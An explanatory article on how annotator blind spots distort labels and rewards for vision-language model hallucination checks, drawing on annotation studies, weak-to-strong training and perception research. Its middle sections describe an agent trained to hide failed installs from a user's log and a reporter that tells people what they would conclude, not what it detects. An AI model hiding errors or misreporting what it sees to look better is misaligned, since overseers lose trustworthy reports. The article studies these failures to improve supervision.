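# Supervising perceptual claims when the model may see details human annotators miss

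## How people judge a model's claims about an image

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read signs and documents, and look for disease in medical scans. A perceptual claim is any statement the model makes about what an image shows, such as "the sign says 40" or "there is a nodule here". If the image does not support the claim, the claim is a hallucination. Developers count hallucinations to compare models, and they train models to produce fewer.

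The person who decides which of a model's claims about an image are true is usually an annotator, who looks at the image, reads the model's text and marks the errors (in medicine the usual word is "reader"). The verdict goes into a dataset as the reference label, which later users treat as the correct answer. This works as long as the annotator can see what the text describes. But people overlook small, faint and unexpected details, and an annotator who misses one may mark a true claim about it as a hallucination. An annotator may also accept a false claim because that part of the image is too blurred for anyone to show that the claim is wrong.

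### From a description to marked claims

A model's description of a photograph often runs to a paragraph and mixes true statements with false ones, so a single verdict on the whole is of little use. Many researchers first split the description into single claims, often using a language model. *IntroConformal* (2026), a paper on factual guarantees for vision-language models, gives instructions for this. Each claim must express one fact, name its subject instead of using "it" or "they", and add nothing to the original. The instructions also remove hedges, such as "possibly", and remarks that no image could confirm or refute, such as "a majestic sight". For example, "A small dog, possibly a terrier, sits by the gate" becomes "the dog is small", "the dog is a terrier" and "the dog sits by the gate".

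Even deciding which claims are checkable takes judgement. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a study of claims about video, annotators disagreed about this mainly because one missed a subtle checkable claim that another caught. The researchers kept every claim that at least one annotator had marked as checkable.

Other projects leave the text whole and have annotators mark the incorrect words. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an entry in a competition on detecting hallucinations, gives the example of an image that shows exactly three apples and an answer that reads "There are five apples and a banana". "Five" is marked as a miscount and "a banana" as an invention.

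Labels for faint details depend heavily on what annotators can do when they are unsure. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, had ten annotators sort segments of 16,000 descriptions into accurate, inaccurate and "analysis" (interpretation, such as a remark on the mood of a street), with "unsure" as a last resort. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026), in *HalDec-Bench*, let annotators choose correct, incorrect or unknown, with unknown meant for cases such as an object too small to recognise or a claim about a smell. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025), in *ZINA*, asked 211 crowd workers to click on the incorrect words in 6,854 descriptions. Their full instructions include no way to record "I cannot tell", so a worker who cannot make out a detail has to either mark the word as incorrect or leave it, which amounts to accepting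 it.

AI models now do some of the labeling. In *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two AI models labeled about 92,000 answers word by word. People then reviewed the roughly 17% of answers on which the models disagreed, plus a sample of 300. Most mistakes that both models made stayed in the labels.

### From marks to scores and rewards

The simplest score is the share of a model's sentences that annotators reject. After excluding every sentence marked unknown, Saito and colleagues found that annotators rejected 6.5% of sentences from GPT-5, a 2025 model, and 26.6% from the older ShareGPT captioner.

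Some benchmarks instead test detectors, programs that look for hallucinations in other models' text, and use annotators' marks as the answer key. In the SHROOM-Visions competition, three annotators marked each answer, and a character gets 0.33, 0.67 or 1.00 if one, two or all three of them marked it (*SKstars at SHROOM*, 2026). Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, who built the underlying dataset, show a French answer about a grazing black sheep in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026). All three annotators marked the words for "black sheep" as invented, and one marked the entire answer, so "black sheep" gets 1.00 and the article before it gets 0.33.

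*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared each detector's marks with these values. One of its measures divides the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. The best systems averaged 0.51 on this measure. If the annotators had wrongly marked a true claim, a detector that correctly left it unmarked would lose points.

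Annotators' marks are also used in training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a reward model, a second network that predicts the annotators' marks. They then had the describing model write 64 descriptions of an image and kept the one with the best predicted marks, which cut the hallucination rate by 55% in a human evaluation. To get one label per sentence, they labeled any sentence with an "unsure" segment as inaccurate, so an annotator's doubt had the same effect on the reward model as a judgment that the sentence was wrong.

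More recent work computes a reward for each caption during training. In *BalCapRL* (2026), one part of the reward is the share of a caption's claims that an AI judge verifies as correct. If the judge confirms nine claims out of ten, the share is 0.90. Adding an eleventh claim that is true but describes a detail too faint for the judge to see would lower the share to 9/11, or 0.82, so the caption would score higher on this part without the extra detail. One judging prompt in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) lets the judge answer TRUE only if a claim is "clearly visible and correct".

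Rewards of this kind often include a second part that measures completeness against a human caption. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) describes how to turn that caption into a checklist in which a colour, material, shape or count weighs twice as much as the presence of an object. This weighting favours fine detail, but only detail the human writer noticed and wrote down.

### The four outcomes

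A model describing a photograph of the front of a house might write, "There is a cat in the upstairs window." The claim is true or false, and the annotator accepts or rejects it.

| | Annotator accepts the claim | Annotator rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A cat is in the window | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| The window holds only a bunched curtain | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

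Suppose a model claims that there is a cat in a window. If the cat is there, the annotator may find it and pass the claim (a correct acceptance), or see only a dark window and mark a hallucination (a false rejection). If the model has mistaken a curtain for a cat, the annotator may recognise the curtain and catch the hallucination (a correct rejection). The annotator may instead make the same mistake, or be unable to tell and give the model the benefit of the doubt (both false acceptances).

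The dataset records only the annotator's verdict, not which of these four cases applies. A false rejection and a correct rejection therefore get the same label, and telling them apart requires going back to the image or the house. A claim that has only been labelled a hallucination is better described as an alleged hallucination.

Two standard measures describe how well a person or a model finds things. Sensitivity is the share of the things present that they report. Specificity is the share of cases without the thing in which they correctly report it as absent. Suppose an annotator looks through 100 photographs of houses, 20 with a cat in the window and 80 without. She reports a cat in 15 of the 20, so her sensitivity is 75%. She wrongly reports a cat in 4 of the 80, so her specificity is 76/80, or 95%.

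Suppose she grades two models by what she saw. The first reports a cat in exactly the 20 photographs that have one. She rejects 5 of its 20 claims, giving it a hallucination rate of 25% although it made no mistakes. The second reports a cat only in the 4 photographs where she mistook the curtain for one, so it gets a perfect score with 4 false claims. Real grading is probably less lopsided, since an annotator who reads a claim about the upstairs window knows where to look, but the error is in the same direction.

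Published figures for detectors are calculated in a similar way, with the labels treated as correct. When Shi and colleagues calculate the share of hallucinated words a detector finds, they count a word as hallucinated if the labelling process marked it.

### Why an annotator rejects a true claim

A false rejection can come about in four ways, and a different check settles each.

The annotator's screen may never have shown the detail. If the annotation software shrinks the photograph to fit a window, the cat may be only a few grey pixels, while the model worked from a larger copy. A reviewer can check this by opening the original file at full size, or enlarging the part in question, and asking the same person again.

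An annotator may also miss a cat in a window because they were looking at the front door, even though the cat was sharp enough to recognise. It is then enough to point at the window and ask again, without enlarging the image. If the annotator now sees the cat, it was visible all along and they missed it through inattention.

Annotators sometimes see the relevant detail but misread it because they lack expertise. Vázquez and colleagues show an answer in which the model reports mathematical symbols on an Arabic protest banner, including a fraction and an equation with a negative sign. Two annotators marked the whole phrase as an error of the type "other", and the third marked parts of it as misread text. Someone who can't read Arabic will struggle to tell whether a stroke is a letter or a minus sign. The remedy is to have someone with the right training look at the same image, which for an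 X-ray means a specialist radiologist.

The remaining possibility is that no human can see the detail at all, because the trace it leaves in the pixel values is too weak or too scattered for the eye. More looking cannot settle this, however good the screen and however expert the annotator. It takes independent confirmation: evidence from outside the image, such as a biopsy, a record, a sharper image or a site visit. For the cat, a second photograph taken at the same moment from closer up would do. (Enlarging the original file would not count, since that is still the same image.)

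Independent confirmation that a claim is true does not show that the model got it from the image. A model that correctly reports a cat in a window could have guessed, because many houses have cats and it noticed a cat flap in the front door. To find out whether the model is guessing, a tester needs many images with known answers, including houses with a cat flap but no cat in the window. There is good reason to say that the model sees something people cannot only if it does clearly better than guessing on these images and experts do not, even when they have full-size images and are shown where to look.

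### When unverifiable counts as a hallucination

Annotators need a rule for claims they can neither confirm nor refute. Mickus and colleagues chose a strict one for their 2026 benchmark of 1,600 human-written answers and 18,400 answers from five models. They told annotators to treat a factual claim as a hallucination if nobody can verify it from the image. Their guide defines hallucinations as text that is inaccurate or "more specific than it should be", given the image. Annotators should mark "This is a beach in Thailand" under a picture of a generic tropical beach, but not "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. They should also mark "The man is a teacher" unless, for instance, he is standing in front of a class.

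The main argument for the rule is that it discourages guessing. A model that writes "Thailand" under every palm beach will sometimes be right, and if annotators gave credit for those lucky guesses, training on their marks would encourage more guessing. A user who also cannot check the claim cannot tell the lucky guesses from the wrong ones. The rule is also practical, because each annotator had about 1,250 answers to judge in a month and could judge them from the image without researching where it was taken.

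A model can still be marked down under this rule when it hedges. Mickus and colleagues call expressions of uncertainty desirable, but their guide protects only the hedging words. If a model writes "this might be Thailand", the annotator leaves "might be" alone and judges whether the image supports "Thailand".

The argument against the rule is that "nobody can verify this from the image" means, in practice, "I cannot verify this from the image". The guide's examples of unsupported claims concern a country, a job and a restaurant's cuisine, which no viewer could determine from the pictures in question. In the case of the cat in the dark window, the evidence is in the picture but the annotator cannot see it. The rule as worded does not distinguish the two cases, so it also penalises a model for seeing better than the annotator. The data would not show how often this happens, because an annotator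 who sees no cat will most likely file the claim under "invention", the same type used for a banana that is not in the image.

The human-written answers cannot help with this either, because Mickus and colleagues told the writers to plant mistakes that an annotator could find from the image without an outside search. Annotators agreed more often on whether these answers contained a hallucination (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on whether randomly chosen model answers did (0.41). Some of that difference presumably comes from asking for findable mistakes.

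Other projects have written different rules. Shi and colleagues told their two AI labellers not to mark a detail as hallucinated merely because it is hard to verify. That rule protects both the true claim about the cat and the false claim about the curtain, so it probably leads to more false acceptances. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) has models sort claims into three categories, including "neutral" for claims the image neither supports nor contradicts. Saito and colleagues use a similar "unknown" label and leave those sentences out of the scoring. Their benchmark therefore doesn't test models on details at the limit of what annotators can see, where a model might have the advantage. Saito and colleagues inspected 539 of the remaining labels and judged 97% correct, but they were also people looking at the same images and could have missed the same details.

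*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), which deals with written answers rather than images, sets out a more laborious procedure. If the reference answer does not settle a claim, the annotator consults outside evidence and does not mark the claim wrong just because the reference omits it. The counterpart for images is independent confirmation. Doctors can often get it for a suspicious lump, and surveyors for a field in a satellite picture, but there is usually no way to go back and check the scene in an ordinary photograph collected from the web.

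## What training does when the annotator cannot see the detail

Suppose a model makes 100 claims about fine details in photographs, and 70 of them are true. Annotators confirm 60% of the true claims and reject 90% of the false ones. They therefore accept 45 claims, 3 of which are false, and reject 55, 28 of which are true. The model's recorded hallucination rate is 55%, although only 30% of its claims are false.

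These figures are invented, but they make it possible to work out what a model would learn from such labels.

### When silence pays better than a true detail

A simple training scheme gives the model +1 for each claim the annotators accept, −L for each claim they reject, and 0 for saying nothing. If annotators accept 60% of true claims about fine details and reject the rest, such a claim earns 0.6 − 0.4L on average. When L exceeds 1.5, this average is negative, so the model scores higher by leaving the detail out, even if it is certain the detail is there. If annotators could see everything, a true claim would earn 1 whatever the penalty.

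Smaller penalties also do some harm, because models are often unsure. If a claim has probability p of being true, annotators accept it with probability 0.6p + 0.1(1 − p). With L = 1, making the claim increases the expected reward only if the probability of acceptance is above 0.5, which requires p to be above 0.8. With perfect annotators, p would only need to be above 0.5. The model therefore learns to leave out details that it is between 50% and 80% sure of.

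Developers may never choose a value for L, the penalty for a rejected claim relative to the reward for an accepted one, but many rewards imply one. BalCapRL includes a reward for the share of a caption's claims that are verified. If nine of a caption's ten claims are verified, adding another raises the expected share only if its chance of acceptance is above 90%, which is the break-even point for L = 9. Adding a true detail with a 60% chance of acceptance would therefore lower the expected reward. A completeness reward can offset this for details that appear in the comparison caption.

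Training can also reward false claims. Suppose annotators give the model the benefit of the doubt on blurred street signs and accept 80% of invented readings. At L = 1, an invented reading gets an average reward of 0.6, three times that of a true fine detail in the example above.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a program infers a score that would explain their choices, and training pushes the model towards outputs with high scores. Earlier theory had assumed that these people see everything that matters.

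In the analysis by Lang and colleagues, the person sees only an observation o, such as a log file, of the events s that took place. From o the person forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each course of events that could lie behind it. They value the observation at the average worth of those events and usually prefer the observation with the higher value. A learner that assumes the person saw everything mistakes this average for the worth of what really happened. If G is the true worth, the learner infers

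G_obs(s) = the sum, over all possible events s′, of B(s′ | o) × G(s′).

Training then maximises how good the work looks to the person.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that installs software. It has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point to the user, and can now try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation doesn't appear in the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5.

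Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. Trying it with errors visible is worth 3.5 points on average, and trying it with errors suppressed is worth 3. But the user sees only the log. If only the driver appears there, either the installation failed and the error was hidden (worth −5 in total), or the agent stopped after the driver (worth 1). If she thinks these are equally likely, she values that log at −2, compared with −4 for a visible failure. Suppressing errors therefore looks better to her, at 4.5 points on average against 3.5, so the trained agent suppresses them.

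Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when people overestimate an agent's work more than they would the truly best policy's, and also rate the agent higher than that policy. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

Training can fail in a different way when the user is more suspicious. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the driver, but the user is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. She then values stopping at −4.4, while an open attempt is worth −2.5 on average, so the trained agent makes an attempt that will probably fail. This is called overjustification, in which people underestimate the agent's work by less but the work itself is worse. Lang and colleagues proved that if the same events always produce the same observation, and training prefers a policy that looks best over one that is best, the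 preferred policy shows at least one of these two failures.

In image description, the events are what is in the scene, and the observation is what the annotator can make out. A model that cannot read a distant sign but writes "the sign says 40" commits deceptive inflation if the annotator cannot read it either and tends to trust the model. Overjustification, despite its name, includes silence, as in the worked example, where the model stops mentioning the cat in the dark window. The annotator then no longer underrates the description, but the description is less useful. The model could also overjustify by adding words, such as three sentences on the outline of the cat's ear when the user only wanted to know that there was a cat.

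#### If the learner knows what the person could see

Lang and colleagues then gave the learner the person's belief as well as the choices. This learner looks for a true score that would have led someone with that belief to make those choices, instead of assuming that a low rating is accurate. In four simulated settings, the standard method chose the wrong policy every time. The informed learner chose the right one in three, though the researchers thought one of those successes was luck.

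The exception was the user who thought the two explanations equally likely. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so this user's choices reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. The learner could not determine the value of each, and its agent kept hiding errors.

An image-description project could try something similar by recording the zoom level on the annotator's screen and the size and contrast of each object. An annotator's rejection of a claim would then be strong evidence of a hallucination if the claim was about a large, sharp object, but almost no evidence if it was about four grey pixels. This should reduce the pressure on the model to stay silent about details that annotators miss. But if annotators respond the same way to a faint cat and an empty window, their answers cannot show which was there, even with a perfect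 account of their eyesight. Finding out requires new information, either from outside the image or, perhaps, from a debate in which a second model points the annotator to the evidence.

The simulations used tiny tasks and an artificial user who weighs probabilities consistently. Real annotators don't, and nobody has a full table of their beliefs. However, Lang and colleagues proved that when the choices leave no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred score.

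### Reporting what is there, or what a person would conclude

A model trained on annotators' verdicts might learn to describe either what it detects in an image or what an annotator would say about it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) draw this distinction using a story about a vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center.

An AI guards a diamond and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The picture can stay the same even when the diamond is gone, for example if a thief swaps it for a fake. To predict the picture correctly in such a case, the AI has to represent the swap internally. Its developers so add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

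Two very different reporters would do well in this training. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. After the swap, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

When people know what happened in every training case, the two reporters, the translator and the simulator, give identical answers, so the labels favour neither. If people sometimes get a case wrong, the labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the translator is penalised for answering correctly. Christiano and colleagues mostly left human mistakes aside because the problem was hard enough without them, but those mistakes are the main difficulty when the details in an image are faint.

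For the cat in the dark window, the translator, which reports what the model sees, writes "a cat", while the simulator, which predicts what the annotator would write, writes "a dark window". On thousands of well-lit photographs they write the same thing. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because the two score equally when annotators see everything, and the simulator scores higher when annotators miss something.

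To distinguish a model that reports what it sees from one that reports what a person would see, a tester needs cases that differ in fact but look the same to people. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, an account of a contest for solutions, considers two worlds, one with a safe diamond and one with a stolen diamond and a hacked camera. The camera shows the same thing in both, so a human simulator, which answers as a person would, has to give the same answers. One strategy is therefore to reward reporters whose answers differ. For images, a tester would need two photographs that people cannot tell apart, one with a cat and one without. If the model describes them differently, it is not purely simulating a person. It could still say the cat is in the wrong photograph, so the tester also needs to know which photograph contains the cat.

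Christiano and colleagues saw some reason to hope that training would produce the translator. The AI has to work out what is happening anyway, and reporting that may be easier to learn than imitating a person's reasoning. Experiments with weak supervisors give some evidence on whether this happens in practice.

### Students that outdo their supervisors

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong "student" models on labels from weaker "supervisor" models and measured whether the students outperformed their supervisors. Most of their tests used text, but one used images. In that test, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that correctly named the main object in 56.6% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The student was a simple classifier on top of DINO, a vision model that had learned from images without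 labels.

Burns and colleagues had AlexNet label 40,000 images and trained a student model on those labels, mistakes included. The student scored 64.2% on 10,000 other images. The same model scored 74.9% when trained on the correct labels. Training on AlexNet's labels closed 41.5% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy the student reached with correct labels.

Later work repeated the result. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports average accuracy over ten runs of 54.9% for AlexNet, 66.8% for the student trained on its labels and 74.5% for training on correct labels, so the student closed 61% of the gap. A student gains by not copying some of its supervisor's mistakes. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), which also repeated the experiment with AlexNet as supervisor, the students that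 fitted its labels less closely were more accurate.

This is encouraging for models that see more than their annotators, since a model can evidently learn what a task is from flawed labels and then do it with its own, better perception. But the experiment only partly resembles human annotation. AlexNet took the place of the annotator and human-made ImageNet labels served as the truth, so the experiment couldn't show a student being right about something people had missed. Results also varied by task. When Burns and colleagues trained models to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the students usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

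Long training can undo the benefit. In several of the text tasks, students with much weaker supervisors improved at first, then got worse as they began to reproduce the supervisors' errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes the same sequence in a mathematical study of small image networks. With plentiful data, the student first corrects its teacher's labels, but further training can make it worse.

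Burns and colleagues partly remedied this by adding a training term that strengthens the student's confident predictions even when they contradict the labels. On language tasks with the largest difference between student and supervisor, the term raised the typical share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%. For image description, it could protect a true claim about a faint cat, but presumably also a hallucination if the model were equally confident of it.

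### Why random errors wash out and systematic ones stay

How far a student model can surpass its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. Burns and colleagues tested this on science questions, using sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different errors. When they flipped correct labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When the errors came from a supervisor that used some of the student's own internal features, the student could reproduce them exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. In an extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question. Students then closed only 0.2% of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy they could reach with correct labels, compared with around 20% on the original tasks.

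Random annotation errors don't depend on what is in the image. If an annotator misclicks on one cat in five, most labels for similar pictures are still right, so the rule that fits the labels best is still "report cats". But if the annotator always misses cats in dark windows, "report cats in lit windows" fits the labels better, and a capable model will learn that rule instead.

The 40% of true claims rejected in the worked example could arise in two ways. If every true claim has the same 40% chance of rejection, annotators still accept true claims six times as often as false ones, and a student can learn to tell them apart. If annotators instead accept every true detail they can make out (60% of them) and reject every one that is too faint (40%), the overall figures are the same, but the student learns to report the details annotators can see and omit the faint ones. Because a faint detail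 then earns −L every time, any penalty above zero is enough to train the student to omit it, whereas in the first case the penalty would have to exceed 1.5.

#### What theory adds

Most of the theory on faulty checkers concerns mathematics and programming, where software decides whether an answer is right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this research, errors shrink the training signal to a fraction J of its full strength:

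J = 1 − (rate of false acceptance) − (rate of false rejection).

In the worked example J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.4, or 0.5. The analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that errors merely slow learning as long as J is above zero. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero the wrong answers take over. An experiment on programming tasks in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) shows how little random errors can matter. With 5% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, the model's best score was 0.892. With 40% false rejections it was 0.891. (Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.)

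By this measure the annotators in the worked example are good enough, but the model still learns to keep quiet if L is above 1.5. This happens because a model describing a photograph can leave the detail out. In a programming task the model has to submit something, so it only matters whether right answers get more reward than wrong ones.

A single value of J also hides differences between details. J may be close to 1 for large objects. For details that annotators cannot see, J is zero if they treat true and false claims alike, and negative if the false claim looks more plausible, as "the window is empty" does when the cat is hard to see. People miss small, faint and unexpected things far more often than other things, so J is probably lowest for the details where a model might have an advantage.

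In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) worked out exactly which of a supervisor's errors a student inherits in a simplified case, with linear students and squared error. The student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one of their examples, two groups of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The annotators' accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how good the trained model will be.

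Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data, however plentiful, cannot in general show which case applies. Agreement among supervisors does not show it either, since they may all make the same mistake. A limited number of correct labels can. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are to choose between and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation. If this carries over to vision-language models, a modest set of images with independently confirmed labels could reveal whether a model has picked up its annotators' blind spots.

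It is unclear whether more capable models inherit more of these blind spots or fewer. A good vision model can easily detect that an object is small, dark and near the edge of the picture, so it could learn to predict when annotators will miss something. Burns and colleagues nevertheless found that larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. They warned that this may not hold for human supervisors. The supervisors in their experiments were smaller AI models, and the students' pretraining (the long first phase of training) had not explicitly taught them to imitate such models. But future models that learn from large amounts of human data will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

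### VCap: learning from incomplete captions

*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies weak-to-strong training to image description. The method begins with a reference caption that may be incomplete and partly wrong. A judge model receives the image, the reference and a new caption from the model in training. It looks for facts that the new caption lacks and for statements that contradict the reference. It counts an omission only if the image confirms the missing fact, and a contradiction only if the image shows that the new caption is wrong.

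Lu and colleagues explain with a small probability model why this might produce captions better than the references. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference mentions m of them at random, and the new caption states c facts correctly. The chance that the new caption covers everything in the reference is

c/N × (c − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with m factors in all.

Suppose a reference mentions two of ten facts, chosen at random. A caption with five correct facts has a 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%, chance of covering both. The chance rises to 62% with eight correct facts and reaches 100% only with all ten. One wrong statement has a 20% chance of contradicting the reference, and two have a 38% chance. The caption with the highest expected reward is therefore complete and free of errors, even though the reference names only two facts. With a longer reference, the reward rises more steeply, but the same caption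 is still best. A model trained to imitate the reference would instead state only two facts.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 29,000 images, using references the same model had written before training. Its average score on CapMAS, a captioning benchmark, rose from 77.9 to 81.5. When they retrained the original model using new references written by the improved one, the score reached 83.5, compared with 81.4 for GPT-5.4. Factual accuracy and coverage both improved, so the model had not simply learned to say less. In both rounds the researchers trained only the language part of the model and left the vision part frozen, so the gains must come from better use of visual information the model already had. This is some evidence that captioning models leave out or garble details they have detected.

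The image contributed less than one would expect from the design. When Lu and colleagues hid the image from the judge, leaving it only the two captions to compare, the CapMAS average after the first round fell by just 0.5 points. When they kept the image but removed the reference, the average fell by 3.9 points, to slightly below the model's score before training.

The probability model assumes that the reference mentions facts at random, but captions don't. Suppose two of the ten facts are so faint that no reference includes them. A caption with the other eight then gets full marks for completeness, and a false statement about the faint two never contradicts the reference. In theory, training would neither encourage nor discourage claims about them. In practice, the judge is also told to check for objects that are not in the image, so a judge that cannot see a faint object may still count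 a mention of it as an error.

Lu and colleagues also asked people to check captions from five models for 500 images. The annotators confirmed 494 errors in VCap's captions and 996 in GPT-5.4's, even though VCap's were about four times as long. One other model, Seed 2.0 Pro, had fewer, with 442. But the annotators only ruled on errors and omissions that a judge model had proposed. They could also mark a proposal as undecidable if the object was too blurred or hidden to tell, which did not count against any caption.

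## Laboratory experiments on what people miss in images

In a laboratory search experiment, the researchers put the target in the image, so they know whether it is there. They can count how often people overlook something visible and test whether the same person overlooks it again. Repeated misses matter most for training, because a model can learn the right answer despite an annotator's random errors but tends to reproduce systematic ones.

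In a common task, people look for a letter T among a dozen or more Ls, then press one key if it is present and another if it is absent. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) note in *Errors in visual search* that people miss 5–10% of the Ts even when every letter is clear.

### Search, recognition and decision errors

In a 1978 study of how people look for lung nodules, Kundel and colleagues used eye tracking to divide misses into three kinds. In a search error, the person never looks close enough to the target to make it out. In a recognition error, the person looks at or near the target but moves on without any sign of noticing anything. In a decision error, the person looks at the target for some time and then misjudges it.

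An annotator could miss the cat in the dark upstairs window in three ways. They might never look at the window (a search error), glance at it and move on (a recognition error), or study the shape and conclude that it is a curtain (a decision error). Pointing at the window helps less with a decision error than with the other two, because the annotator has already studied the shape.

People commonly miss things in images because they don't look at them, look but don't notice them, or notice but misinterpret them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for rare letters. The students missed 32% of the targets. In about 18% of the trials with a target, they never looked at it, and in another 14% they looked at it and still answered "absent". *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports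 that 60–80% of radiologists' errors are failures to notice an abnormality and the rest are misinterpretations. That split depends on colleagues agreeing afterwards that the abnormality was visible, and Brady warns that people who know the outcome overestimate what they would have seen.

People sometimes fail to report an object partly because they are cautious about saying they saw it. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which people who said they had noticed nothing unusual still did better than chance when asked whether the object they had missed was on the left or the right, or whether it was red or blue. An annotator who says there is no cat in an image that contains one might likewise do better than chance if asked which of two windows the cat is in.

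### The gorilla in the lung scan

People who are concentrating on one thing often fail to notice an unexpected object, even when it is fully visible. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count the passes in a basketball video, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in five sets of lung scans. In the last set, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. The 25 people without medical training who were also tested all missed it.

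Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) reviewed the gorilla study and 13 other papers in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. They count a miss as inattentional blindness only if the object was entirely unexpected, the task did not require finding it, and the researchers directly measured whether people noticed it. The gorilla study comes closer to this standard than most, although it lacks an exact definition of which answers counted as noticing. It is good evidence that trained people can look straight at a large object and not report it. It is weak evidence of how often radiologists miss disease, because they look for disease but have no reason to look for a gorilla. Only 4 of the 49 participants noticed the gorilla, too few to determine whether expertise helps.

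In another experiment in the review, closer to clinical work, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The final scan also contained a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three radiologists didn't report the mass, and 15 didn't report the lymph nodes. Hults and colleagues hesitate to call this inattentional blindness, because radiologists know that such findings can turn up and may be partly watching for them. The distinction hardly matters for a dataset, because the finding is missing from the record either way.

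Experts missed less than novices in one experiment and more in another. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. But when anaesthetists and medical students watched a video of an operation, 83% of the students and 42% of the anaesthetists noticed the patient's head move. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) also reports that expertise can increase inattentional blindness, possibly because experts know which parts of a scene usually matter and give less attention to the rest.

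An annotator who reads "there is a gorilla in the left lung" will look for a gorilla and almost certainly find it. Inattentional blindness is therefore unlikely to cause many false rejections when a claim names the object and its location. It is probably more harmful when people write the reference captions, because a judge that later compares a model's description with such a caption may mistake a true claim about an overlooked object for a fabrication.

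### Vague targets

Annotators often look for something they expect but cannot picture in advance, such as when they are told to mark any error. Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, used a similar task. Volunteers memorised pictures of three particular objects, such as one mug, and the names of three categories, such as "animals", then searched for any of the six. In an earlier experiment with this task, people missed 36.6% of the category items when these were rare, but 3.6% of the particular objects.

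The researchers tried three remedies. In the first, every tenth display had a box around an object, and volunteers only had to say whether that object was a target. They missed just 2% of the boxed category items, so they could recognise them, but they did no better when they had to search again. Asking for separate answers about the particular objects and the categories didn't help either. Only the third remedy worked. Volunteers used a checklist to confirm whether each target was present, which took them much longer.

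Splitting a model's description into single claims for annotators to judge one by one creates a checklist of this kind. This is probably safer than asking them to mark whatever is wrong in a paragraph, but it only covers details the model mentioned.

### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The usual explanation for this "low-prevalence effect" is that people stop searching sooner and demand more evidence before they answer "present".

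A July 2026 meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues), supports the second part. It pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to answer "present", by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change.

The shift was larger, by about one standard deviation, in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, which strengthens the habit of saying it. Annotators seldom get immediate feedback on each answer, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and they start counting borderline cases as the rare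 thing. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, so the pooled average may be too high.

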